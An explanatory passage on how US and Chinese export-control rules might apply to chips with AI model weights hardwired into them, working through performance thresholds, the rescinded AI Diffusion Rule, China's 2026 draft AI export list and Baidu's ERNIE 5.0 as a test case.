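US rules can apply to a hardwired chip in two ways, as a powerful chip or as a container of controlled weights. The rules for chips depend on performance and on performance relative to die area, not on intended use, so a chip is not automatically exempt because it runs only one model. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that several general-purpose processors may already have needed a licence for export to China under these thresholds, whether or not regulators intended it.

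It isn't obvious which side of the line the HC1 would fall on. The performance figure multiplies trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. Each token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. If the chip handles inputs of 8 bits:

17,000 × 8 billion × 2 = 272 trillion operations a second

272 × 8 = 2,176

The main threshold set in 2023 was 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 5.92 per square millimetre. The HC1's density would be about 2.7, so neither threshold would restrict it. But the rules count theoretical peak performance, and a single user keeps only one of the 32 layers busy at a time. If all the layers could work at once for different users, the performance figure could be 32 times higher, nearly 70,000.

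For a short time, the United States also planned to control weights directly. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the rule created a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. It also covered some weights produced abroad. According to CSIS, a foreign model could fall under the rule if it was trained on US-controlled hardware, unless its developer published the weights. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

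The rule would not have covered most models that fit on one chip. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per weight for each token. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 7 × 10²³ operations, about 1/140 of the threshold. A 20-billion-weight model would need over 800 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A trillion-weight model that uses all its weights for every token would need only about 17 trillion, so a closed model spread over 50 chips could easily have been covered.

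It is less clear whether exporting the chips would then have counted as exporting the weights. US export regulations define technology broadly and include information that someone can learn by visual inspection. A lawyer could argue that this covers vias viewed under a microscope. Another could reply that nobody can see the vias in a sealed chip without destroying it. The answer might have depended on how practical it is to read out the weights.

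China's proposed rules raise a similar question. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November. Companies must already register before exporting the listed technologies, and exporting includes transferring ownership abroad or licensing them for use there. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, reports in *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences.

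*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict a model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Restricted technology would need a licence. The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on the country's most sensitive data. Technology already public through open release or academic papers would be exempt.

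This draft may or may not cover a chip that contains a restricted model. The commerce ministry told journalists that products made with the listed technologies are not covered. The announcement expressly includes key solar-industry equipment that carries a listed technology, but it has no matching sentence for AI. That suggests a hardwired chip would count as an ordinary product.

But the ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that installing a restricted model locally abroad counts as a technology export, while selling access to it over a network or running a lightweight version on a user's device does not. The main test, the spokesperson said, is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A rack of 50 hardwired chips looks more like a local installation than a lightweight version on a phone, and if the buyer can read the weights, the technology has clearly moved.

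A Chinese company that had its chips made abroad would also have to send the factory the mask patterns, which contain the weights. The draft offers automatic licences for having chips made abroad, a provision probably written for ordinary chip designs. The list also includes some chip designs. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions AI chips with dies placed side by side or stacked, which a company might want for a large hardwired model.

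Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would be a good test case. 荣 describes it as a closed model with more than 2 trillion weights, so it exceeds the draft's limit and doesn't qualify for the exemption for public technology. At 20 billion weights per chip, it would need over 100 chips. If the ministry treated the chips as products, Baidu could sell the set abroad without a technology licence, though it would need one to send the same weights as a file.
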